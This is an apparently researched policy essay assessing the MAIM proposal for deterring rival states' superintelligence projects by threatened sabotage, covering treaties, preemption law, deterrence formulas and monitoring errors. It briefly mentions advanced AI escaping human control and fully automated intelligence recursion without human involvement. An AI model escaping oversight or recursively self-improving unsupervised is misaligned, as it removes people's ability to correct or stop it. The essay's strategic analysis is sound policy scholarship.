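*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that under MAIM, computer security must be strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and sabotage it. When Hendrycks announced the paper, he recommended putting security against terrorists ahead of security against superpowers, which he described as daunting to achieve and arguably much less crucial. Delaney similarly advises against pursuing security level 5, the top of a scale, which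 means protection from the most capable states.

Another LessWrong commenter doubted that security would stay strong enough to stop terrorists but too weak to stop states. The commenter expected efforts to keep terrorists out to become efforts to keep everyone out, especially as AI makes it easier to rewrite software and prove mathematically that it works as intended. The objection has some merit, since a company that repairs a flaw closes it to terrorists and Chinese intelligence alike. But states can also recruit employees or tamper with hardware before delivery, so security would probably remain weaker against them than against terrorists, though the gap might become too small to support a deterrent.

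AI could also make attacks more powerful. The commenter who dismissed cyberattacks allowed for this, but expected AI-built defences to catch up soon after. Mowshowitz thinks human saboteurs will become less effective as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors. Delaney's commenter imagines AI coding agents testing a developer's entire codebase and replacing the staff a foreign agency might have recruited.

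Nobody in this exchange shows that defence will prevail over attack, and an attacker might need only a brief advantage at the right moment. But the country furthest ahead would presumably have the best AI for protecting its own project and attacking everyone else's. Its project would then become harder to disable while its rivals' projects became easier to disable, which is the reverse of what MAIM needs.

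### What "default" can mean

The second commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's post, who advised states to preserve their mutual vulnerability, conceded much of this. The commenter lists changes that could end that vulnerability: training might need less computing power or less centralisation, developers might tighten their security, and states might harden their data centres. States might still agree to keep their computing power concentrated, tell each other how much they have and what they are using it for, and leave it unprotected in various ways. A single country could impose some of these conditions by threatening sabotage, but others would need both sides to agree.

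The comment is unsigned, so it can't count as a concession by Hendrycks or his coauthors. But they make a similar point in the paper's abstract, where they write that maintaining MAIM "could require care".

"Default" therefore fairly describes where the United States and China started, since their largest AI projects were exposed in 2025 and the giant data centres still are. But it is a poor description of what will happen if nobody intervenes, because companies routinely fix security flaws and look for cheaper ways to train models, and governments protect whatever they come to regard as vital. Mowshowitz made the same point in March 2025, when he wrote that anyone who wanted to preserve the existing conditions would have to do it deliberately. So the forecast that projects will stay vulnerable depends on governments taking the advice to keep them that way.

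Rival powers have agreed to stay vulnerable before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one. A country with good defences might be tempted to strike first and count on them to stop whatever missiles the victim had left. Fear of that would push the other side to build more missiles, or to launch early in a crisis. MAIM's advice against hardening data centres follows the same reasoning.

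The comparison shows that the idea isn't absurd, but AI would be harder to cover by treaty. Missile defences needed large radars and launch sites that satellites could see, and they had few other uses. Good computer security, by contrast, protects a company from ordinary criminals as well as foreign governments, and one LessWrong commenter found it very difficult to imagine anyone persuading the world that a well-secured computer is an illicit threat. A treaty also couldn't easily stop researchers from finding a more efficient algorithm. Missile defence was also expensive and unreliable in 1972, so the two governments gave up something neither could yet do well.

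The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences. Thirty years would be more than enough for Hendrycks and Khoja's purposes. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed it after both had spent decades building nuclear weapons and knew what the weapons could do. The United States and China would have to accept similar limits before either had built a superintelligence, while each still had some hope of being first.

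## Do the dangers come from deterrence or from the race itself?

As long as American and Chinese AI projects remain exposed, each government can attack the other's, whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja base the central part of their reply on this. They agree with their critics that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early and that a sudden breakthrough could surprise it. But they deny that these dangers are unique to MAIM, and argue that many objections to the proposal are really objections to racing to superintelligence.

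### The baseline argument

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would risk mistaken attacks even if nobody adopted MAIM. Governments still couldn't see clearly how far their rivals had got, and they would know that a rival might leap ahead without much warning. A government that expects a rival to dominate it has reason to attack while it can, and with poor information it may attack early or by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM should be judged by whether it lowers this risk. They believe it does, by turning "unstructured preemption" into a steadier kind of deterrence.

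Their example is Russia, which has a weak AI industry. If Russia lost hope of disrupting other countries' projects or stealing their best models, it might prefer outright preventive war, and it wouldn't need a doctrine to reach that conclusion.

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND critique, describes the baseline in much the same way. Like Rendall and colleagues, he argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could lead a state to attack first.

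So the baseline is dangerous, but Hendrycks and Khoja overstate how dangerous. They write that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". But a rational state can decide that attacking would be worse than waiting, as the trailing country does in Pruet and colleagues' example when AI improves gradually. Mazarr, another of the RAND critics, wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking about preventive attacks. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

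### What a sabotage doctrine would add

Racing is dangerous, but that doesn't mean announcing a policy of sabotage would make it less so. The contributors to the RAND collection have similar worries but recommend quite different remedies. Sarah Kreps blames the long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage blames speed, because it makes companies and countries cut corners, and wants common standards and verification. Mueller's options for averting attacks on AI projects include hardening and hiding the projects, the opposite of what MAIM calls for.

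A doctrine could help by making states' reactions easier to predict. A government that knew what would provoke its rivals to attack could avoid doing it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the threat of attack alone might lead countries to police themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that in a race each side tries to slow the other down while speeding itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. But the same paper warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

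A doctrine could also create its own dangers. Mazarr thinks it would commit both countries to threatening war over ambiguous conditions, and he repeats the RAND critics' prediction of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. That gives a state threatened with a strike a reason to develop superintelligence faster. A government that had publicly promised to act would also find it harder to hold back in a doubtful case.

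Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side expects an attack and tries to strike first. This would be a danger of deterrence itself, but it should be weaker than the nuclear version. A nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles the enemy would have fired back, but wrecking a rival's data centre leaves its missiles and hackers untouched, so the rival can still sabotage the attacker's project, as the second commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's post observed. Striking first might gain the attacker some time in the race, but it wouldn't make the attacker much safer.

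Hendrycks and Khoja also give MAIM credit for measures that don't depend on threats. Governments could tell each other what alarms them and inspect each other's data centres without threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states won't rush into verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. That is plausible, but the case for the doctrine then depends on whether the threat produces more cooperation than suspicion, and they offer no evidence about that.

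Researchers could gather evidence by running the same tabletop exercise with and without a declared doctrine, then comparing how early the teams attack and how often they do it by mistake. If China responded to American talk of sabotage by becoming more willing to accept inspections, that would favour the doctrine, while if it started burying its data centres, that would count against it. It also matters whether either government has plans to attack, because if neither does, there is no "unstructured preemption" for a doctrine to improve.

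Israel set a rough precedent in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor and then declared that it would not let its enemies develop weapons of mass destruction. Iraq carried on in secret, and Syria later secretly built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The declaration stopped neither country and gave both a good reason to hide their work. It may have discouraged others from starting, though, and the countries Israel was threatening had little ability to threaten it in the same way.

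### Forecast, advice and prophecy

As Wildeford and Delaney complained, the original paper mixes its forecast with its advice, which makes the baseline argument harder to judge. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the forecast has already come true. Hendrycks and colleagues write in the abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in an appendix, where they deny advocating attacks, they write that the dynamic "may soon exist".

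Delaney later separated the forecast from the advice. The forecast is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because other countries will sabotage its projects or threaten to. The advice is that the safest of the likely paths is for the United States and China to improve their AI slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people who care about the outcome should try to bring this about.

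A reader can accept either conclusion and reject the other. Delaney estimates a probability for the forecast but not for the advice, which depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much good a slower race would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on it being close to certain that states will attack each other's AI projects anyway. If they will, a doctrine can hardly make things worse and might bring some order. But by Delaney's figures, the chance of Chinese sabotage serious enough to set American developers back six months is only 42%. In many of the other cases, there would be no serious attack for a doctrine to restrain, and encouraging governments to prepare for one could cause it.

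A reader on LessWrong raised a related worry while recommending the paper. The reader thought the authors kept presenting what they wanted as inevitable while also arguing that it was a good idea, as though trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The reader had the same complaint about *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series of essays on the race to superintelligence.

This worry is reasonable because MAIM depends largely on what governments believe. Hendrycks and his coauthors want each state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that every state knows about it and knows that the others know. But Hendrycks said in the March 2025 podcast that China probably wasn't thinking this way yet, so somebody would have to spread the idea. Delaney suggests, among other things, that people who prefer MAIM to an American race make China more worried about racing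 and draw up war plans for halting a rival's project. Following these suggestions would make the forecast more likely to come true.

A self-fulfilling prophecy can prevent a conflict. Washington might never bid for sole control of superintelligence because it believes that rivals would stop it. But if Beijing comes to believe that Washington is about to attack its laboratories, that belief could start a conflict. Publicising MAIM encourages both beliefs, and Hendrycks and his coauthors can't control which one a frightened government will act on.

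### Who is the aggressor?

The RAND critics called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They say the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to keep some balance of power.

Both sides could be right, because a state can legitimately defend itself with a coercive threat. All deterrence is coercive, since it uses a threat to change what someone else does. Whether sabotage would count as self-defence depends largely on how imminent the danger is.

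Mueller and coauthors' *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study of American security policy, explains the usual distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. A state attacks preemptively to strike first when it believes its enemy is about to attack. It attacks preventively when the threat is more distant but it would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the enemy to grow stronger. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption. The Osirak raid and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were preventive. International law accepts true preemption as self-defence, but usually not prevention.

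By this standard, most maiming attacks would be preventive, because a country building superintelligence would still have to finish the system, use it to develop weapons and decide to use them before it attacked anyone. Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote of "preventive sabotage" in the original abstract. In the later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear development. But attacking a nuclear programme before it has produced a weapon is what RAND means by prevention. The Bush administration stretched the word "preemption" in the same way in its 2002 National Security Strategy.

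A better argument for the reply is that rivals may get no later chance to defend themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. Some international lawyers would let a state act against a more distant attack if waiting meant losing its last chance to stop it. RAND treats preemption and prevention as two ends of a continuum, and finds that striking first becomes more attractive as the enemy's attack becomes more certain and the advantage of going first grows. Sabotaging an intelligence recursion that was well under way, in a country openly seeking dominance, might come fairly close to preemption, but bombing a half-built data centre would not.

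Self-defence also has to be necessary and proportionate. Briefly disrupting a training run is easier to justify than firing missiles, and both are harder to justify if the attacker hasn't tried to negotiate. The United Nations Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, so even announcing a policy of preventive strikes would be legally doubtful. The law of self-defence also fits the danger of losing control poorly, because a government that lost control of its AI wouldn't have chosen to attack anyone, although its neighbours might have just as much to fear.

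Governments would also disagree about which side was the aggressor. Washington might build superintelligence to stop China from building it first, and regard its own project as defensive and Chinese sabotage as aggression. Beijing could view its own project and American sabotage the same way.

### Will norms adapt?

Wildeford and Delaney observed that governments treat AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change. Once that happens, they write, states will not find it hard to justify disrupting a rival's project, at home or abroad. How much norms would have to change depends on the kind of attack. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far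 outside the accepted rules.

Hendrycks and coauthors cite the acceptance of mutual assured destruction (MAD) as a precedent, but the norm around MAD allowed states to threaten retaliation, not to strike first. Even preemption can be too politically damaging. RAND recounts that Israel decided in October 1973 not to strike Egypt first, although doing so would have had considerable military advantages.

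More recent events give Hendrycks and Khoja some support. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that a state will target such buildings. But Iran was already at war when it attacked the data centres, and neither attack hit the territory of a nuclear-armed country.

If governments come to accept preventive sabotage, they will have to accept it from their enemies too. Russia could use the same justification to attack an American data centre on suspicion alone, and Washington would find it harder to condemn the attack.

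## Can the threat of sabotage deter without nuclear-style retaliation?

Even if governments accepted preventive sabotage, threatening it would help only if the threat changed a rival's choices. Nuclear weapons are the usual evidence that a threat can do this, and Hendrycks and colleagues encouraged the comparison. They chose a name that echoes MAD, called MAIM similar to it in their abstract, and set the two side by side in a figure.

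### Measured against the nuclear standoff

Wildeford and Delaney think MAD works because seven conditions make devastating retaliation highly likely. By their account, MAIM clearly meets none of the seven.

| What makes MAD work | Doubt about MAIM | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear red line, the launch of nuclear weapons | AI advances in small steps, none of them as unmistakable as a launch | Absent |
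| The victim can see an attack coming | States could hide AI projects, and outsiders could misjudge what a system can do | Absent |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Absent |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break through defences | Doubtful |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage might fail, and the owner could rebuild or move | Doubtful |
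| It is hard to lose control of the weapons | Advanced AI might escape human control | Doubtful |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments don't yet think in these terms | Absent |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM as though it worked by retaliation. Under MAIM, rivals disable a project when they see it as an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked them, so they don't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Nobody needs to prove who carried out the sabotage either, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching device. Hendrycks had already told Frazier and colleagues in March that the acronym was largely an allusion and that MAIM and MAD differed in many ways.

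This removes the doubts about attribution and about surviving a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney were thinking of AI used as a weapon, such as a swarm of autonomous programs with no clear operator. The second commenter under their post found this confusing, since MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AIs. The commenter added that a missile strike on a data centre is easy to trace.

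Attribution still matters for part of the plan, because Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild sabotage to warn a developer that it has crossed a line. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers. Even if it suspects sabotage, its government has to know which country to negotiate with. But anonymity also gives the saboteur less to fear, which may make it more willing to act.

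The danger of losing control of an AI supports MAIM because it gives rivals another reason to stop a project. But it also makes the standoff less safe than a nuclear one. Warheads stay in their silos until someone launches them, whereas both countries would spend the standoff running AI systems just below whatever threshold they had agreed on.

The other four objections still apply. Red lines are unclear, and states still need to see what their rivals are doing, although they are now looking for a dangerous project instead of an incoming missile. An attack might also fail, and governments don't yet share an understanding of the situation, though Hendrycks and Khoja hope continuing talks will provide one.

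In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney mention a nuclear case that is closer to MAIM than MAD is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, and for other countries the red line is building a bomb, not launching one. Like MAIM, preventing a country from acquiring a bomb doesn't depend on retaliation. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that this red line is also fairly clear and visible, so the footnote gives Hendrycks and Khoja a better comparison but doesn't solve the remaining problems.

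### Why MAD can survive some doubt

Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAD has lasted even though reality has strained its assumptions of rational leaders, secure retaliation and overwhelming arsenals. They don't give examples, but China in the 1990s is one. It had only about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland, and deterrence held even though the United States might have been able to destroy them on the ground.

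The mathematics of a first strike helps explain why. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper that compares the nuclear standoff with a race to AGI, gives the value of a nuclear first strike as

πV − (1 − π)D − I

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, V is the value of winning, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike. Striking pays only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

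Suppose, for illustration, that I is 10 and D is 1,000. An attacker with a 50% chance of success would need a prize worth more than 1,020, and even one with a 90% chance would need a prize worth more than about 122. Retaliation would do so much damage that even a small chance of it can deter, which is why MAD can work even with weak arsenals and uncertain forces.

The paper finds no credible second strike in the AGI race. In its model, waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely, so even a very costly one doesn't affect whether a country goes ahead. MAIM is meant to supply the missing threat. But sabotage mostly takes away the prize and adds little further damage, so it has to be much more reliable than nuclear retaliation to deter as well.

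Writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr makes a related historical argument. He argues that the Cold War was stable because both sides knew they could not strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM makes striking first the policy, which he says inverts the logic of MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the same distinction, but if the two schemes work so differently, MAD's success is poor evidence that MAIM will succeed.

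Their other evidence has a similar problem. In the March interview, Hendrycks observed that China could take down the American power grid but doesn't, since the United States would probably do the same to China. This is also deterrence by retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja's only example of preemption is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not retaliate in kind.

MAD's record may also be less reassuring than it looks. Rendall and colleagues think that nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, and that its success so far has made governments complacent. This is less of a problem for MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja want to last only for some years.

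### Would the attack work?

Hendrycks and Khoja treat doubts about the reliability of retaliation as another case of judging MAIM by the wrong standard. But Wildeford and Delaney also asked whether sabotage would stop a project. That question matters just as much if the sabotage is preemptive, and arguably more, because a failed attack leaves the project running and angers its owner.

Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and cited the original paper and its critics for differing views.

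Wildeford and Delaney note that a government may also decide against sabotage if it expects the target to withstand the attack, even without a counter-threat. The target would then be using deterrence by denial against a threat that is itself meant to work by denial. It is therefore important that rivals believe each other capable of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says each side would need that ability and enough visibility for the arrangement to be stable.

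### Why not race anyway?

A harder objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if sabotage works. The RAND critics argued that a state halting its own AI development bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the programme either way. If so, the state may as well race and hope that the attack fails. Abecassis similarly argued that a mere delay seems too small a loss to deter a country that seeks world dominance or fears being dominated.

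An example with invented numbers shows when they are right. Suppose that halting is worth 0 to a state, and that racing is worth

(1 − q)V − qC − K

on average. Here q is the chance that rivals disable the project, V is the value of the prize, C is any punishment that comes on top of losing the project, and K is the cost of trying. This is the formula for a nuclear first strike with different letters, so it allows a direct comparison with MAD.

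If V is 100, K is 10, q is 0.8 and rivals add no punishment, racing is worth 20 − 10, or +10. The state therefore races, even though it expects to fail four times out of five. If rivals add a punishment of 20, racing is worth 20 − 16 − 10, or −6, so the state does better to halt.

The RAND critics are therefore right that losing the project does little to separate the two choices, since a state that races and fails ends up only 10 worse off than one that halts. But it doesn't follow that a state will always race. Even without punishment, racing stops being worthwhile once q rises above 0.9, because winning is then too unlikely to justify the attempt. As Abecassis puts it, denial may be too weak if it can't "all but guarantee" failure. A punishment of 1,000, on the scale of nuclear retaliation, would lower the threshold for q to about 0.08.

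The prize may also be worth much more than 100. If V is 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, sabotage without punishment has to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter. At q = 0.8, rivals would need to add a punishment of about 240. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to depend on punishment in the end, with rivals threatening things unrelated to AI. Abecassis notes, drawing on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, that credible denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate, an advantage that a scheme gives up if it needs punishment.

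The top of the original paper's escalation ladder did include threats to assets unconnected with AI, so C was never zero. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja write only that states could consider "sober next steps" if milder ones fail. Fear of punishment also plays a part in Delaney's estimate, in which the United States backs down partly because it fears a major war.

The example also overstates how well sabotage deters, because it treats a disabled project as worthless. If the owner can rebuild and still expects to get half of the prize, racing is worth 20 + 40 − 10, or +50, instead of +10. A rival could reduce that value by using the delay to catch up, but only if it was already close behind.

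Abecassis accepts that the threat of sabotage might deter a cautious government. The average of +10 combines a 20% chance of gaining 90 with an 80% chance of losing 10, and such a government might turn down that gamble, especially if failure could also start a war. But fear of a rival or a sense of crisis could make leaders more willing to gamble than usual.

The RAND critics also overstate what a state gives up by halting. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion, so a country could stop short of one and keep its data centres, its commercial models and most of its research. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that great powers could keep competing in robotics, chips and drones. If missiles destroyed a country's data centres, it would also lose the ordinary uses of AI. That loss has the same effect as a larger C, even if the attacker hits nothing outside the AI industry.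 This argument helps less with milder sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, because the data centre survives. Hendrycks and Khoja don't make the argument explicitly, but it answers the equal-cost objection more directly than the arguments they do make.

### Could it help without stopping anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND critics' objection by saying that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Even if a rival pursued superintelligence no matter what, they argue, threats of sabotage would force it to spend money on protection, leaving less for research. In the example, if hardening raises K from 10 to 25 while q stays at 0.8 and C at 0, racing is worth 20 − 25, or −5, so the added cost is enough to deter.

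But a state hardens its project to make sabotage less likely to succeed. If the same spending cuts q to 0.6, racing is worth 40 − 25, or +15, up from +10 before. In this example, spending 15 on hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers q by more than 0.15, so a state that expected a smaller reduction would race without hardening.

The result of −5 could arise if rivals answered the hardening with stronger attacks, leaving the state with the same 80% chance of failure after spending 15 more. It could also arise if the threat had first pushed q up to 0.95, and hardening only brought it back down to 0.8. In both cases, the extra spending deters because rivals' sabotage can keep up with the defences. If rivals can't keep up, forcing a state to protect its project may leave it slower but more determined, with less to fear from the next threat.

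Slowing a rival can be worthwhile because it gives others time to catch up or negotiate. The example doesn't account for how long protection would take, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it would take a long time. But delaying a state's progress is different from convincing it not to race.

Their argument about safer methods is better. They want to threaten especially dangerous ways of developing AI, above all a recursion, so that a rival that insists on continuing will choose a less risky method. Suppose a recursion is still worth +10, as in the first version of the example. A slower approach under close human supervision offers a smaller prize of 40, but rivals tolerate it more, so q is only 0.2. At the same cost of 10, the slower approach is worth 32 − 10 = +22. The state would switch to it, even though the threat wasn't strong enough to make the value of a recursion negative.

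The equal-cost objection has little force here, because the state keeps its programme and changes only how it runs it. But rivals must be able to tell the slower, safer approach from the faster one, and must leave the slower one alone. If they fear any American superintelligence, however carefully the United States builds it, they will attack both, and the threat of attack gives the state no reason to be careful. Safer methods reduce the danger of losing control, but they don't reassure a country that mainly fears domination.

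Hendrycks and Khoja also think the threat would reveal a rival's intentions. If a state hardened its project, refused to be open about it and ignored several rounds of milder sabotage, others would have "ample confirmation" that it was hostile. Refusing every inspection and offer of talks would be worrying, but hardening is much weaker evidence, because any state that expects sabotage has a reason to protect itself. Mazarr, for example, recommends hardening and dispersing American AI infrastructure to avoid war, in a strategy that also includes a promise not to attack other countries' projects.

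A government might learn little from seeing a rival harden its projects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it thinks the rival is equally likely to want dominance or merely security. States that want dominance harden their projects 90% of the time, and those that want security do so 60% of the time. Seeing the rival harden should then raise the estimated chance that it wants dominance from 50% to only 60%. The more openly a government threatens sabotage, the more often peaceful states will harden too, and the less it can learn from seeing a state harden.

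### Two standards of success

These arguments set a lower standard than the original one. The aim in the 2025 paper was a standoff in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested, in a newsletter summarising the paper, that the threat of intervention alone could deter destabilising projects. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless.

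They then return to something like the original standard. A few paragraphs after writing that MAIM "does not need to prevent ASI development", they say they don't believe a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected the response they describe. They conclude that "MAIM deters destabilizing ASI projects".

Both statements can be true. MAIM might deter reckless or one-sided projects while allowing superintelligence to arrive later, under terms that other countries could accept. It is also reasonable to argue that a policy will probably work and would still do some good if it didn't. But the evidence that MAIM will probably work is weak. To explain what would deter a rival, Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same warnings, hardening costs and rising pressure that they had just defended as useful if deterrence failed. They give no further reason to think that sabotage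 would succeed often enough, or that the punishment would be severe enough, to make racing a bad choice.

Whether MAIM deters a determined rival or only slows it down matters to a government deciding whether to adopt the policy. If it deters, the government may never have to attack anyone. Otherwise, the government will have to carry out its threats, probably more than once, against a country that is getting better at withstanding them.

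## Can states tell when a rival has gone too far?

A threat of sabotage can push a rival towards safer methods only if both governments can tell the safe methods from the dangerous ones. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that they could, because AI improves in many small steps. A country could therefore approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", taking steps too small for any one to justify an attack.

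MIRI's essay sets three tests for a red line. A state must be unable to do what its rivals fear without crossing the line, and the rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Abecassis thinks monitoring is especially hard because AI skills are so general. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended that. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools. Foreign governments have to judge these abilities from a distance, and even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do.

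Hendrycks and Khoja reply first that the original paper does name a line, the intelligence recursion. If a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation with no human involvement, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted". Their second reply, which they consider more important, is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance. States can leave their limits vague, keep discussing them, and use mild sabotage early on to show a rival that it has gone too far. They accept that a limit can be too vague to be useful, as when a state threatens to attack if a rival reaches "AGI".

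### Do vague limits work?

One of Hendrycks and Khoja's examples is the law, which constrains people with terms like "reasonable" that nobody defines exactly. They say that tax law is one of the only areas without such terms, and that it is particularly fragile as a result. They are wrong about American tax law, which lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses and a "reasonable" allowance for salaries. But their broader point is sound, because an exact threshold encourages people to stop just short of it. If states threatened to attack any training run above a certain size, developers would plan runs slightly below that size. A vaguer limit would leave them unsure how far they could safely go.

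Vague legal terms work because courts interpret them. A judge decides what was reasonable and explains why, and people can then learn from past cases what the word means in practice. The losing side can usually appeal. Under MAIM, the government that felt threatened would decide whether its rival had behaved unreasonably and then carry out the punishment itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja's other example is the American power grid. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken the grid down. But a country at peace with the United States has little reason to. And in 2024 American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had been inside the networks of energy, water and other companies, in some cases for at least five years, so that they could disrupt services in a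 crisis. Vague threats may have deterred a blackout but not the preparations for one, and with AI, rivals would mostly want to prevent the preparations.

Delaney has a better example. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would respond. This shows that an uncertain response can deter, but NATO can track the jet on radar, so the only uncertainty is about what NATO will do. The same is true of Taiwan, since China could not invade it unnoticed. In a standoff over AI, governments would also be unsure what their rivals were doing. A developer is more careful when it doesn't know how rivals will respond, but rivals who don't know what the developer is doing are more likely to attack the wrong project.

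Dialogue can help with the first kind of uncertainty. China could tell the United States that it would not tolerate fully automated AI research, but it would still have to find out whether the United States was doing any. Each government would also have a reason to claim that it would attack sooner than it really would, and the other would learn to discount such claims.

Mild sabotage is more convincing than talk because it uses resources and carries some risk. But the target has to work out what it did wrong. A laboratory might start training a larger model, automate more of its research and sign a contract with the armed forces, all in the same month. If its computers then failed, it wouldn't know which of these had alarmed Beijing unless someone told it. States therefore still need to talk about limits, though early sabotage can support those talks.

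### Arnold's four problems

Arnold argues that there are four reasons states would struggle to observe each other's progress. The first is that they would rely on misleading indicators. The original paper emphasises computing power, chips and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and satellites can't detect them. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. R1 only narrowed DeepSeek's gap with the leading American companies, so the surprise did little strategic harm, but an intelligence service could miss a more important advance in the same way.

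The second reason is that monitoring helps only if states see a rival's progress early enough to act on it, and a sudden breakthrough might not leave enough time.

Third, the work is spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen American ones developing frontier models and several more in allied European countries, many of them with several sites. China can probably monitor its rival more easily, because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but they also have close ties to a government that can watch for spies with few legal restraints. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that AI-assisted verification will help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that the necessary tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

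Finally, spying can provoke a rival. A spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too, and the laboratory's government can't tell which the spy came for. Both governments would also have good reason to spread false information to make their own projects look less advanced, since a rival is less likely to sabotage a project that seems to be behind.

These problems can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, a state sees a threat that isn't there. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is pursuing superintelligence, and prepares to sabotage the effort, when China is really about to launch a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, a state misses a real threat. For example, American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China might reach superintelligence first.

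Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would have poor visibility into rivals' projects in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the problem, but it doesn't show that governments' decisions to sabotage would be accurate. Accuracy also matters more under MAIM, because misjudging a rival's project could lead a government to attack it by mistake, whereas a government that never intends to attack can make the same error without harming anyone.

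### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government examines 1,000 suspect projects, of which 50 are real recursions. Its monitoring catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will then raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms will be true. Although the monitoring is fairly good, most of the alarms are false because harmless projects are so much more common.

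The result depends on how many governments are watching and how much evidence they require. The original paper says a project can expect to be disabled if "any rival" thinks it poses an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous government decides whether to act. The table compares the first case with two others, one in which any of three governments may act alone and one in which a single government acts only if two checks agree. It assumes that all governments and checks are equally accurate and err independently.

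| Who must be convinced | Real recursions flagged (of 50) | Harmless projects flagged (of 950) | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government, one check | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Any one of three governments | about 50 | about 257 | 16% |
| One government, two checks that agree | 32 | about 10 | 77% |

The last row supports Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder. A government could answer the first alarm with a mild measure, then wait for the second check before doing anything harsher. But it would miss 18 real recursions instead of 10, and the second check would take time. The two checks also have to rely on different evidence. If both were based on a data centre's electricity use, for example, they would tend to be wrong in the same cases.

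A frightened government might not wait. If p is the chance that an alarm is true, M the harm from ignoring a real recursion and E the harm from attacking a harmless project, then attacking at once looks better than ignoring the alarm when

pM > (1 − p)E

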